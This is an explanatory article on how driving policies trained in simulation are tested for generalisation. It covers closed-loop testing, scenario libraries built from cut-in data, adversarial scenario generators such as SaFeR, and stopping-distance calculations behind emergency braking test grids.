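# Testing whether driving policies trained in simulation generalise to unseen traffic and road conditions

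## What is a driving policy trained in simulation, and what would it mean for it to generalise?

A driving policy is the program in an automated vehicle that turns what the vehicle observes into steering, braking and acceleration, or into a planned path that a simpler controller follows. It is usually a neural network, a function with many numbers that are adjusted during training. Developers do much of the training and testing in a simulator, because it can produce a near-collision every few seconds without anyone getting hurt. But a policy trained this way has been exposed only to the roads, traffic and hazards its simulator produced. To find out how it handles others, testers run it through scenarios, which are short sequences of events on a given stretch of road, such as a car ahead braking hard. It is much less clear how much passing those scenarios reveals about the policy's performance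 in conditions they don't cover.

A simulator works in small time steps. At each step it gives the policy an observation, receives an action, moves the vehicle under test (the ego vehicle) accordingly, and moves the other road users. Observations differ a lot between simulators. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) extends a very fast simulator, PufferDrive, for testing. Ten times a second, PufferDrive gives the policy 7 numbers for the ego vehicle, 8 for each of the 31 nearest road users and 7 for each of 128 pieces of road. CARLA, which *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) calls the de facto standard in driving research, can instead render camera images and laser range measurements, from which the policy has to work out where the other cars are.

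### Three ways to train a policy

The simplest method is imitation learning, in which the policy learns to copy an expert driver. Developers collect $N$ pairs of a situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the expert took in it, then adjust the policy $\pi$ until its average error $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell(\pi(s_i), a_i)$ is small (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*). The expert may be a human driver in a recording, or a program inside the simulator that has every car's exact position. The known weakness of this method is covariate shift. Good drivers rarely drift towards the edge of the road, so the data contain few examples of recovering from it. A small error then takes the policy into a situation it has no example for, where it makes a larger error.

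Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy acts, the simulator returns a reward $r_t$ at each step $t$, and training increases the expected total $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 gives earlier rewards more weight. Developers typically reward progress and comfort and penalise collisions and leaving the lane. The policy can discover manoeuvres that nobody showed it, but it needs millions of trials and learns only what the reward covers. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a policy with a reward for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road. It drove assertively and scored poorly on comfort and lane keeping.

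Self-play is reinforcement learning in which copies of the policy also drive the other cars. Nobody has to write a model of other drivers, and the traffic becomes more skilled as the policy does, but the policy encounters only versions of itself during training. GigaFlow, a large self-play system, drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days of training.

### Open loop, closed loop, and how the other cars move

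The easiest test to run is open-loop. The tester feeds the policy recorded observations and measures how far its planned path lies from the one the human driver took. This test has a serious limitation, because the policy's decisions don't affect what it sees next. *CriticalScenes* (2026), which presents a method for generating dangerous test cases, notes that a path that looks reasonable beside the recording may go wrong once the policy has to replan repeatedly from wherever its last plan left it. Rahmani and colleagues report that on nuScenes, a popular collection of recorded drives, simple networks that received only the ego vehicle's motion came about as close to the human path as elaborate systems with cameras. Most of the recordings show straight driving, where holding the current speed is nearly always right.

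In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what happens next. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway roadworks, tested the same two policies in both open and closed loop. Only the closed-loop test showed a trade-off between progress along the route and safety, because in the open-loop test the recording fixes how far the car gets.

In a closed-loop test, the tester must choose how the other vehicles behave. Under log replay, they repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) argues for log replay in testing because every policy faces identical traffic and errors in a model of other drivers cannot affect the score. But replayed vehicles cannot respond when the ego vehicle departs from the recording. In *AETHER* (2026), which tested four policies with both replayed and reactive traffic,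 39 to 47% of log-replay runs ended in a collision, mostly because a replayed car drove into an ego vehicle that was no longer where the recorded one had been. Letting the same cars react cut those crashes from 195 to 9 in 656 paired runs. Collisions that were the policy's own fault went from 113 to 139, a difference that chance could explain. A raw crash count under log replay can therefore be mostly artefact, so interpreting it requires knowing which vehicle hit which.

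Reactive traffic needs a model of how people drive, and the usual choice is a formula, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM):

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the driver's desired speed, $s$ the gap ahead, $s^*$ the gap the driver wants to keep, and $a$ the maximum acceleration, while $\delta$ sets how acceleration falls off near $v_0$. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car speeds up to $v_0$. As the gap shrinks to $s^*$, that term grows until it cancels the first, and the car slows down. Such cars stay in lane and behave predictably. *nuPlan-R* (2025) calls this traffic rigid and replaces it with traffic whose behaviour a neural network has learned from data. The choice of traffic model matters. When *AETHER* replaced its own reactive traffic with a few IDM cars, about half the runs changed outcome and the scores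 rose, although part of that effect must come from there being fewer cars.

(Usage varies. Abdelhamid, Vater and Ajanovic (2025), in *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making*, call their simulation open-loop because the other cars follow fixed paths, even though the policy's own actions do change what it meets. By the more common definition it is a closed loop with non-reactive traffic.)

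### Time to collision and the operational design domain

Time to collision (TTC) is a standard measure of how urgent a situation is. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012), on emergency braking systems, defines it as the distance between vehicle and target divided by their relative speed at a given instant. If the ego vehicle travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 40 m behind a car doing 15 m/s, the gap closes at 10 m/s, so the TTC is 4 seconds.

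That figure assumes that both vehicles carry on at their present speed, as Euro NCAP's *AEB C2C Test Protocol* (2017), from the European crash-rating programme, states. TTC is therefore a good description of a single moment but a rather poor one of a developing situation. If the car ahead is in fact braking at 5 m/s² and the ego vehicle does nothing, they meet after about 2.5 seconds. Two cars travelling 5 m apart at the same speed have no finite TTC, even if the gap looks alarming.

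A test result also needs a statement of the system's operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), following the engineering standard SAE J3016, defines this as the operating conditions for which a system is specifically designed, including geography, time of day, environment and traffic. The glossary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a system meant only for controlled-access motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings. If that system fails in snow, it has not failed to generalise as its makers promised, because snow is outside its ODD. But even an ODD this narrow contains far more situations than any simulator will run. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) also point out that an ODD lists conditions without giving their frequencies.

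### The generalisation gap

A policy generalises to the extent that it performs as well in conditions it did not train on as in those it did. The usual measure is a subtraction. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the generalisation gap of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \text{train}) - R(\pi, \text{test})$$

where $R$ is the average score over the training conditions or the test conditions. "Zero-shot" means that the policy gets no further training before the test. Dividing the gap by $R(\pi, \text{train})$ gives the relative form, the percentage lost.

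A policy can have a small generalisation gap and still drive badly. Gerstenecker and colleagues scored policies from 0 to 100, combining the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. PlanT 2.0 scored 87.8 on familiar routes and 73.3 on altered versions of them, a drop of 14.5 points, or 16.5%. An older policy, TCP, dropped from 24.7 to 24.5, or less than 1%. By this measure TCP generalises almost perfectly, but it drove far worse than PlanT 2.0 in both settings. The 2021 survey makes the same point with a policy that acts at random, which will probably have a gap of zero. The survey recommends looking at test performance first and using the gap as a supplement.

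The choice of score also affects how large a drop in performance looks. If a policy avoids a crash in 99% of familiar runs and 97% of unfamiliar ones, its success rate falls by about 2%, but its crash rate triples, from 1% to 3%. For safety, the increase in crashes is the more worrying result.

A gap in performance between familiar and unseen conditions measures generalisation only if the two sets of conditions are comparably difficult. *Context-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2025) reports its results as relative gaps but leaves out overtaking, because a faster opponent is harder to overtake for any driver, even one familiar with such opponents.

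### Six kinds of shift

A policy can face very different kinds of conditions it did not train on, and one example is enough to distinguish them. In this example, the policy has trained on thousands of runs in which the ego vehicle follows another car at 25 m/s on a straight, dry motorway in daylight. The gap is 20 to 60 m, and the car ahead then brakes at 2 to 6 m/s². A test can depart from this training (a distribution shift) in six ways.

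1. New parameter values. The scenario type is the same, but the test uses a gap of 37 m with braking of 5.3 m/s², a combination that never came up, or goes outside the old ranges to 8 m/s². (A type with ranges is a logical scenario, and a single run with every value fixed is a concrete one.) Values inside the ranges are the mildest shift there is, and still not trivial. If both cars brake equally hard and the policy starts one second late, it uses up 25 m of gap, so it stops safely from 30 m and crashes from 20.
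2. A new scenario type. A car from the next lane cuts in and then brakes, or the car ahead swerves out of the lane and uncovers another one braking. The physics of stopping is unchanged, but the policy has to notice something else, often with less time. Abdelhamid and colleagues trained policies on one of these types and tested them on the others; the policy that knew only the braking car did much worse on both cut-ins and cut-outs.
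3. A new road layout. The same car brakes just past a bend, or on the exit of a roundabout. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests for this by dividing a map of Parma: 40 urban sections for training, and 10 held-out sections, some of them motorway, for testing only. The loss can be drastic. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), three learned policies trained in one CARLA town averaged success rates of only 6 to 14% in four other towns.
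4. Differently behaving traffic. Road and starting positions stay the same, but the driver ahead brakes in two stabs, or the one behind follows so closely that a hard stop is dangerous too. Distelzweig and colleagues found that self-play policies which almost never caused a collision among their own copies caused them at roughly ten times the rate among IDM cars.
5. A new appearance or new weather. It is night, or raining, or the braking vehicle is a low trailer of a kind the policy has never seen. For a policy that works from camera images, everything has changed although no car moves differently. One that receives lists of positions and speeds will not notice, unless the wet road also makes its own car slower to stop.
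6. The move from simulator to road. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts the differences into visual ones, differences in how vehicles respond, and differences in how realistic the traffic is. Real brakes, real cameras and real drivers all arrive together, and the tester can no longer vary one and hold the rest still.

Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that policies transfer from CARLA to real roads, and they call robustness in CARLA necessary but not sufficient for real robustness. Even "necessary" may be too strong, since a camera-based policy could do badly on CARLA's artificial images but handle real ones.

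### Why success on one kind says little about another

In the 2021 survey's terms, a change of place alters the situations in which a run starts, a change in weather or light alters what the policy sees in a given situation, and a change in road surface alters the result of a given action. A policy can therefore fail at night because it doesn't see a car it would have braked for correctly, or fail on a wet road because it misjudges the surface, even if it sees everything around it.

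Generalisation also depends on what the policy has learned. A policy that has learned to brake when the brake lights ahead come on will pass every test with new gaps and new braking rates, but it will hit the stationary car that a cut-out reveals. PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact position of every object, showed a similar weakness in *Fail2Drive*. It scored 100 when steering round roadworks, but 0 when the testers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. Across the four strongest policies in that study, scores fell by an average of 7.2% when the reason to slow or stop looked unfamiliar, 33.6% when the car had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, and 53.6% when the situation demanded unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

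The clearest evidence comes from changing one condition at a time, as Mallak and Maalouf (2026) did in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*. They used VISTA, a simulator that builds its images from real recordings, to test policies that steer from camera images. Averaged over their policies, performance fell by about 31% when moving from countryside to town, about 31% when moving from day to night, and only about 7% in rain. One policy, trained on a rural road on dry summer days, completed 98.2% of its runs when the season changed to spring but 60.6% when the road became urban, so testing only the seasons would have missed this weakness.

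The losses from different shifts also do not simply add together. The same policy did better in town at night (84.8%) than in town by day, yet for the policies as a group, changing both spring to summer and day to night brought a loss of 81%. These runs each lasted under seven seconds and tested steering more than braking, so the percentages will not apply to situations such as a car stopping ahead. The irregularity is harder to dismiss, because it means that a tester who has measured each shift separately still cannot calculate the combined effect of two. Even Mallak and Maalouf's coarse grid, with two kinds of road, four seasons, three kinds of weather, day or night, and cars or animals, has 96 combinations.

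## How is a scenario library built?

Nobody can run every combination of road, weather and traffic, so testers use a scenario library, an organised set of scenarios meant to represent the rest. To build one, they turn a description of where the system should work into hundreds or thousands of runnable tests, and each step leaves something out. A motorway cut-in is simple enough to illustrate every step. A slower car moves from the next lane into the lane of the ego vehicle, which has to brake. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes a library of cut-ins based on recordings of drivers in Michigan.

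### From words to ranges

The builders begin by choosing the ODD. *A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies*, published by ASAM, an industry association that maintains file formats for simulation, uses the example of a lane-keeping system for speeds below 60 km/h on roads without pedestrians. The library for that system would include cut-ins but no crossing pedestrians. The standard for this step, ISO 34503 (2023), specifies how to describe an ODD in terms of scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. For the cut-in, the ODD can be a straight, dry motorway in daylight.

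Next, experts list in words what can happen there. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, named these descriptions functional scenarios. One example is "A slower car changes from the right lane into the ego lane, ahead of the ego vehicle." Menzel and colleagues want experts to use a fixed vocabulary, because they otherwise describe the same event in different amounts of detail. The vocabulary depends on the system. For example, a motorway pilot needs words for weather, which a system that parks cars in a garage may not need.

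A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. The two parameters in the Michigan library are the gap $R$ between the cars at the moment of the cut-in (0 to 90 m) and the rate $\dot R$ at which the gap changes (−20 to 10 m/s). A negative rate means that the ego vehicle is catching up. Menzel and colleagues also allow a logical scenario to include probability distributions, correlations (wide lanes go with gentle curves) and conditions (an overtaking car must be faster than the one it overtakes).

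With only two numbers to describe a lane change, *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (2019) explicitly assumes that the other car keeps a constant speed after cutting in and that road conditions never vary. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) reconstructs a cut-in from Waymo's recordings in which the constant-speed assumption fails. The other car started its lane change 12 m ahead of the automated car and was the faster of the two, so the gap would have widened if both had kept their speeds. Instead, it shrank to 5 m within 2.5 seconds, and the other driver braked so sharply that the automated car was at one point closing at 4.4 m/s.

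De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, measured how much such simplifications matter. They ran four simple driver models against recorded cut-ins and simplified versions of the same cut-ins, and counted how often the result switched between pass and fail. One simplification followed UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for approving automated lane keeping, and assumed a constant forward speed and a steady sideways drift across a 3.5 m lane. Others added constant braking, made the lane change instantaneous, or compressed the recorded movement into three to five numbers. The choice of simplification changed the results significantly. The size of the change depended on the scenario type, the driver model and the pass criterion, and some alternatives matched the recordings better than the regulation's version did. Adding parameters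 could capture more of the recorded movement, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and so does the data needed to estimate how likely each combination is.

### From ranges to runnable tests

A gap range of 0 to 90 m includes a cut-in 4 m ahead of a car that is closing at 20 m/s. Hardly anyone drives like that, so builders fit a probability distribution to recorded behaviour. An early attempt, *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario* (2016), used data from 98 cars that had covered over two million miles in three years. Of the 403,581 lane changes recorded, it kept the 173,692 in which the gap was closing and compared how well 17 standard distributions fitted them. A Pareto distribution fitted the inverse of the gap best, and exponential distributions fitted the inverse of the time to collision best.

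The 2020 library is based on 414,770 cut-ins from the same Michigan programme and estimates the joint probability of gap and speed difference. Drivers accept a short gap more readily when they are pulling away from the car behind than when it is catching up fast, so fitting the two separately would generate many cut-ins that nobody would attempt. With more parameters, the dependence between them gets harder to describe. *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (2025) uses copulas, functions that describe the dependence between quantities separately from the distribution of each one. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) trains a small neural network for each logical scenario and scores how natural a set of values is by the probability density the network assigns to it.

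The Michigan library samples its ranges in steps of 2 m and 0.4 m/s, which gives 45 × 76 = 3,420 concrete scenarios, each with fixed values. In one of them, the car cuts in 20 m ahead while the ego vehicle closes at 6 m/s, a TTC of 3.3 seconds. The builders then kept 342 of these scenarios, choosing them by how often each occurs and how hard it is for a simple driver model.

*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of "concrete". A scenario can be concrete in its attributes, like the one with 20 m and 6 m/s, or in its trajectories, which specify every vehicle's position at every moment. The same attributes fit many trajectories, so two simulators can run a scenario with identical attributes and have the other car steer differently.

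### Is it possible, and could anyone avoid the crash?

Some combinations of values are no use as tests because no driver could survive them. For a cut-in at constant speed, a short calculation finds most of these. If the ego vehicle closes at speed $\Delta v$, reacts after a time $\tau$ and then brakes at a rate $b$, it avoids the other car only if

$$R > \Delta v\,\tau + \frac{\Delta v^2}{2b}$$

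The "careful and competent" human driver in Regulation 157 has a delay of 0.6 s and brakes at up to 7.59 m/s². With these figures, a car closing at 6 m/s needs about 6 m, so the cut-in at 20 m is easily solvable. A car closing at 20 m/s needs 38 m. Roughly a tenth of the 3,420 concrete scenarios fail this test, and a crash in one of them reveals nothing about whether the policy reacted well. (The regulation's driver also takes a moment to build up full braking, which makes the real limit slightly stricter.)

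This formula ignores steering and doesn't help when several vehicles are moving at once. One alternative is to check whether a very good driver can handle the scenario. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) uses a rule-based expert with privileged information and counts a scenario as solvable if the expert doesn't crash. It reports a solvability rate of nearly 100% after adjusting its generator to leave the expert a way out.

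*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for manoeuvres that would avoid hazards emerging from behind other vehicles. Its program tries up to 1,316 combinations of braking, accelerating and swerving, starting when the hazard becomes visible. If one works, the program labels the scenario "Reactive". If none does, it tries starting earlier, at the moment the hazard would have become visible with nothing blocking the view, and labels the scenario "Anticipatory" if a manoeuvre then works. When a policy hits a car that cuts in from behind a lorry, the label helps show whether the policy braked too late or should have slowed down before the car was visible.

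The search has an unfair advantage because it uses every vehicle's future path. But of 484 Reactive scenarios, 378 (78%) remained avoidable when the response started half a second late, so most don't depend on perfect timing. One successful manoeuvre proves that a scenario is solvable in that simulator, but a scenario may be solvable even if 1,316 manoeuvres fail.

Checking only whether a planner crashes cannot reliably replace the search. Ma and colleagues tried a filter that keeps a scenario if the planner crashes when the hazard is hidden but not when the planner can see through the obstruction. In 35 of the 56 scenarios the filter kept, the planner missed a safe manoeuvre that still existed after the hazard came into view, so poor visibility alone did not explain the crash.

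For policies that drive from camera images, a scenario's images must also pass inspection. *CriticalScenes* reports 1,060 attempts to add a dangerous vehicle to a reconstructed street. The vehicle had a feasible path in 979 of them, but 188 scenarios remained after selection, checks of geometry and image quality, and human review.

### Labels, layers and files

A library with thousands of entries is only useful if testers can search it. The usual system sorts the contents of a scenario into six layers and comes from PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated motorway driving. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) describes the layers as follows; the right-hand column applies them to the cut-in.

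| Layer | What it holds | The cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road geometry and characteristics | Straight motorway, two lanes |
| 2 | Traffic infrastructure | Speed limit signs, barriers |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | None (could be roadworks) |
| 4 | Vehicles, people and other moving objects | Ego vehicle; car 20 m ahead, 6 m/s slower |
| 5 | Weather and other environmental influences | Dry, daylight |
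| 6 | Digital information, such as maps and radio messages | None |

The Michigan cut-ins differ from one another only in layer 4, so even a policy that passes all of them has not been tested in rain or on a bend. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (2020) later extended the scheme from motorways to towns. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) lists the revised version, which puts objects that guide traffic in layer 1 and roadside structures in layer 2. Two libraries that both use six layers may therefore put a speed limit sign in different layers.

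The cut-in must be written in a format the simulator can read. ASAM OpenDRIVE describes the road, with its lanes and signals. ASAM OpenSCENARIO describes the cars' starting positions and speeds, a trigger such as "when the gap reaches 20 m", and the action that follows, here a lane change. OpenSCENARIO contains no driver model or advanced vehicle dynamics, so the simulator has to supply both. This is another reason why the same file can run differently in two simulators.

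A scenario becomes a test case when someone adds the expected behaviour, for instance that time to collision (TTC) never falls below 1 second. Testers often want to vary values in the scenario and the test case together, but ASAM admits that OpenSCENARIO's method for varying parameters is insufficient for this. In ASAM's example, any important new scenario that turns up during testing goes back into the database.

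ISO 34504 (2024) defines categories and tags for labelling scenarios, so that a search for "cut-in, motorway, rain" can work across libraries from different makers. ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), provides the framework that connects all these steps and gives guidance on scenario-based safety evaluation during product development. It applies to limited-access highways, so a developer of a city robotaxi cannot adopt it as is. It groups dangerous scenarios by whether they disturb perception (sun glare on a camera), interaction with other traffic (a cut-in) or control of the vehicle (a sudden gust of wind).

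### What each source of scenarios leaves out

Crash records contain the events that matter most, but they leave out drivers who met the same situation, such as a cut-in, and braked in time. The records therefore cannot show how common the situation is. The 2025 study of copulas has the same problem because its emergency-braking data covered only critical situations, so its probabilities describe that subset and not traffic in general. The study argues that validation needs only the probabilities of critical scenarios. But these seem insufficient for estimating a crash rate per kilometre, which also depends on how often critical situations arise. Crash records also reflect the mistakes of human drivers, so they can miss mistakes that only a driving policy would be likely to make. In *Fail2Drive*, for example, PlanT 2.0 failed to recognise roadworks because the cones were missing, which few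 people would do.

Naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of ordinary traffic, supply the missing everyday cases. De Gelder and Op den Camp searched for cut-ins in highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, treating each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the ego vehicle. They tagged the actions ("changing lane", "braking") and status ("leading vehicle") of the vehicles around it, with start and end times, then searched for the combination of tags that makes a cut-in. They found 2,992 cut-ins, of which only 362 involved a noticeably slower car less than two seconds ahead.

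None of the 362 came close to a collision, so the researchers made them more dangerous by running each one ten times, with initial time gaps from 2 seconds down to 0.2. These tests combine real steering and speeds with artificial gaps, and a driver with a car 0.2 seconds behind might never have changed lane. Hard cases can be very rare in recorded traffic. In *OnCue*, replaying 33,648 recorded drives as they happened produced three suitable conflicts with a hidden vehicle, while the generator produced 13,572 from the same drives.

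The count also depends on how a scenario is defined. *The highD Dataset* (2018), which introduced the recordings, found 850 cut-ins from the right among 5,600 lane changes. *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data and their Domain-Knowledge-Guided Clustering* (2026) starts a new scenario only when the ego vehicle's behaviour changes, so a cut-in that didn't make anyone slow down would not count. For recordings from a car's own cameras, *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) applies logical rules to a graph of the objects in view and their relations, and can add a condition such as braking at 3 m/s² or more.

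Lists written by experts and regulators can include situations that no camera has recorded. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), from the French transport ministry, gives the aim as covering the widest possible range of "reasonably foreseeable" situations. But a list omits whatever its writers failed to foresee. It also doesn't show how often each situation occurs, and its choices may be arbitrary. Regulation 157's method for deciding which collisions are preventable considers three types of scenario (cut-in, cut-out and a braking car ahead), and de Gelder and Op den Camp note that it doesn't explain the parameters it uses.

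Automatic generation can fill gaps that the other sources leave. In adversarial search, a program alters another vehicle's movements until the ego vehicle crashes or nearly does. Learned generators train on real traffic so that their output resembles human driving. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path. Each step also shifts the result to lower a chosen objective function. Penalising closeness to the ego vehicle makes the other driver careful, while rewarding a collision makes the other driver try to hit the ego vehicle.

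Language models can write scenario scripts from plain-English descriptions. Li and colleagues say this is efficient but needs extensive prompt engineering, and that it is hard to guarantee varied behaviour or compliance with traffic rules. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) instead has the language model draft a formal specification, which software can at least check scenarios against.

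A program can generate ten thousand cut-ins overnight, but generation doesn't show how often any of them happens on a road. Different sources of scenarios have different gaps, so it makes sense to combine them. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a seven-step workflow that includes a stage for this, called "scenario fusion".

### One generator in detail

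Generated scenarios should be difficult, realistic and solvable, but these aims conflict, because the surest way to cause a crash is to leave the ego vehicle no escape, and the most realistic traffic is uneventful. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to meet all three aims. It takes a recorded scene, selects one vehicle that interacts with the ego vehicle, and lets a program drive it. Twice a second, the program chooses an acceleration and a turning rate from 63 × 63 = 3,969 combinations.

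A neural network trained on Waymo's recordings first gives every combination a probability, based on the road and on how all the vehicles have moved so far. The program keeps the 20 most probable, so that the vehicle always does something a human driver might do. A second network then estimates for each of the 20 whether the ego vehicle could still escape. It approximates the quantity

$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\,\max_{t}\, h(s_t)$$

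where $h$ is −1 while the two vehicles are more than 0.3 m apart and 16 when they are closer. The maximum picks out the worst moment of a run, and the minimum picks the best possible way of driving, $\pi$. If $V^*$ is −1, some way of driving keeps the vehicles apart throughout; if it is 16, none does. Nobody can try every way of driving, so the network learns from 300,000 simulated interactions. Among the combinations that leave an escape, the program chooses the one that brings its vehicle closest to the ego vehicle. If none leaves one, it takes the combination with the lowest estimate of $V^*$. In one example, a car that had stayed in its own lane in the recording now cuts in sharply and forces the ego vehicle to slow down.

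Cui and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 Waymo scenes and 1,000 from nuPlan. For difficulty, they counted crashes when the ego vehicle repeated its recorded path without reacting. For solvability, they handed it to a learned planner, DiffusionPlanner, and counted how often it got through. For realism, they compared the attacking vehicle's speeds with those of the recorded one, where 0 means an identical distribution. The number of combinations that the program keeps at each step turns out to matter a great deal:

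| Combinations kept | Crashes, ego vehicle not reacting | Solved by the planner | Difference from recorded speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 |

With 10 combinations, the traffic is realistic but mostly harmless. Increasing the number from 20 to 50 adds few crashes and triples the deviation from recorded speeds. Whether the planner can solve the scenarios depends more on the second network. Without it, crashes rose to 82.7%, but the planner solved only 52.7% of the scenarios. An older generator, ADV-BMT, caused crashes in 91.5% of the Waymo scenes, and the planner solved 32.4%.

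Twenty looks like a good compromise, but two of the measures are weak. The crash rate measures only how often a car that ignores its surroundings would be hit. DiffusionPlanner avoided most of those crashes, so the scenarios are not very hard for a planner that reacts. A scenario counts as solvable only if DiffusionPlanner can solve it, and DiffusionPlanner also drove the ego vehicle in a third of the interactions used to train the second network. Cui and colleagues conclude that most of ADV-BMT's collisions are theoretically unavoidable, but their evidence is that one planner failed to avoid them, and *OnCue* found that planners crash in many scenarios where a crash is avoidable.

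Scenarios generated to be difficult for one driving policy can be easier for another, even one with no training. *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula* (Niu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used 65,494 extreme scenarios in which one to four vehicles attack the ego vehicle on a straight three-lane motorway. The vehicle that the generator had worked against crashed in 53,040 of them, or 81%. An untrained policy crashed in 38% according to the main results, though a count in an appendix comes to 62%.

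Niu and colleagues suspect that the scenarios had overfitted to the original vehicle. The attackers follow fixed paths, as in log replay, so a car that drives differently may never meet them. After training with their best method, the new policy avoided a crash in about 80% of the scenarios. The crash labels alone cannot show whether the crashes in the other 20% were unavoidable or the policy hadn't learned to avoid them.

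## How are emergency braking and speed control tested?

Braking for something ahead is the easiest driving task to test, because testers can use a short calculation, like the one for cut-ins, to work out beforehand in which runs a car can avoid a crash. The same calculation shows how a policy can pass every test on one road and crash on another, even though it behaves the same way on both.

### Stopping distance

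A car travelling at speed $v$ covers a distance $v\,t$ during the delay $t$ before its brakes take hold. If it then slows at a constant rate $a$, it needs $v/a$ seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is $v/2$, so it covers another $v^2/(2a)$. The stopping distance is therefore

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) travels 4.2 m during a 0.3 s delay before braking. On a good dry road, where it can brake at about 9 m/s², it needs another 10.7 m to stop, for a total of 14.9 m. On a slippery road that allows only 5 m/s², it needs another 19.3 m, for a total of 23.5 m.

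Suppose a policy has trained only on dry roads and has learned to brake for a stationary car at a time to collision (TTC) of 1.2 s. At 50 km/h, it starts to brake 16.7 m from the car. On the dry road, it stops with 1.8 m to spare. On the slippery road, it has 12.5 m left after the delay and hits the car at $\sqrt{13.9^2 - 2 \times 5 \times 12.5} \approx 8.2$ m/s, or about 30 km/h.

Dividing the stopping distance by $v$ gives the smallest TTC at which braking still works:

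$$\text{TTC}_{\min} = t + \frac{v}{2a}$$

| Speed | Dry road, 9 m/s² | Slippery road, 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.8 s | 1.1 s |
| 50 km/h | 1.1 s | 1.7 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.8 s | 3.1 s |
| 130 km/h | 2.3 s | 3.9 s |

A fixed threshold of 1.2 s is enough up to 58 km/h on the dry road but only up to 32 km/h on the slippery one. A test on the slippery road at only 30 km/h would therefore result in a pass and miss the fault.

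Darkness mainly lengthens the delay before braking. If the policy takes 0.2 s longer to recognise the car at night, its vehicle hits the car at about 15 km/h even on the dry road. Testers therefore have to vary speed, grip and light together.

Dubey, Agrawal and Kasad (2020), in *Autonomous Braking and Throttle System*, give an early example of how a policy could acquire such a threshold. They used reinforcement learning in CARLA to train a policy that approached a stationary obstacle from 60 m away at 30 to 100 km/h. The reward penalised coming within 5 m of the obstacle, which counted as a collision, and stopping much too early. The second penalty is sensible because a car that stops far short of every obstacle is impractical. But together the two penalties push a policy towards braking late, and how late it can brake depends on the road it trains on.

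The policy received the obstacle's relative position and speed over the last ten steps (one second), but not the road's grip. At best, it could infer that the road was slippery from how slowly its speed fell after it began braking, which might be too late. Stopping from 100 km/h within the available 55 m requires a deceleration of at least 7 m/s². If grip limits deceleration to 5 m/s², no policy could pass the test from above 84 km/h.

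### The test grids

Organisations that test emergency braking in production cars arrange their scenarios in grids. Unlike the policies described so far, these braking systems intervene only at the last moment and were not necessarily trained in simulation. But the grids are the most carefully specified braking tests available, and a simulator can run them.

The most detailed current grids are in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). Each row is a speed. In the rear-end tests, each column is an impact location, the point across the car's width where the target's centre would strike if nobody braked. At 50%, the car and the target are in line. At −25% or 125%, the target's centre is outside the car's width and only their corners would touch.

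Three of the grids cover a car ahead in the same lane:

- The target is stationary, and the car approaches at 10 to 80 km/h.
- The target moves at a steady 20 to 70 km/h, and the car approaches at 30 to 130 km/h.
- Both travel at the same speed, between 30 and 130 km/h and one second apart, and the target then brakes at 4 m/s².

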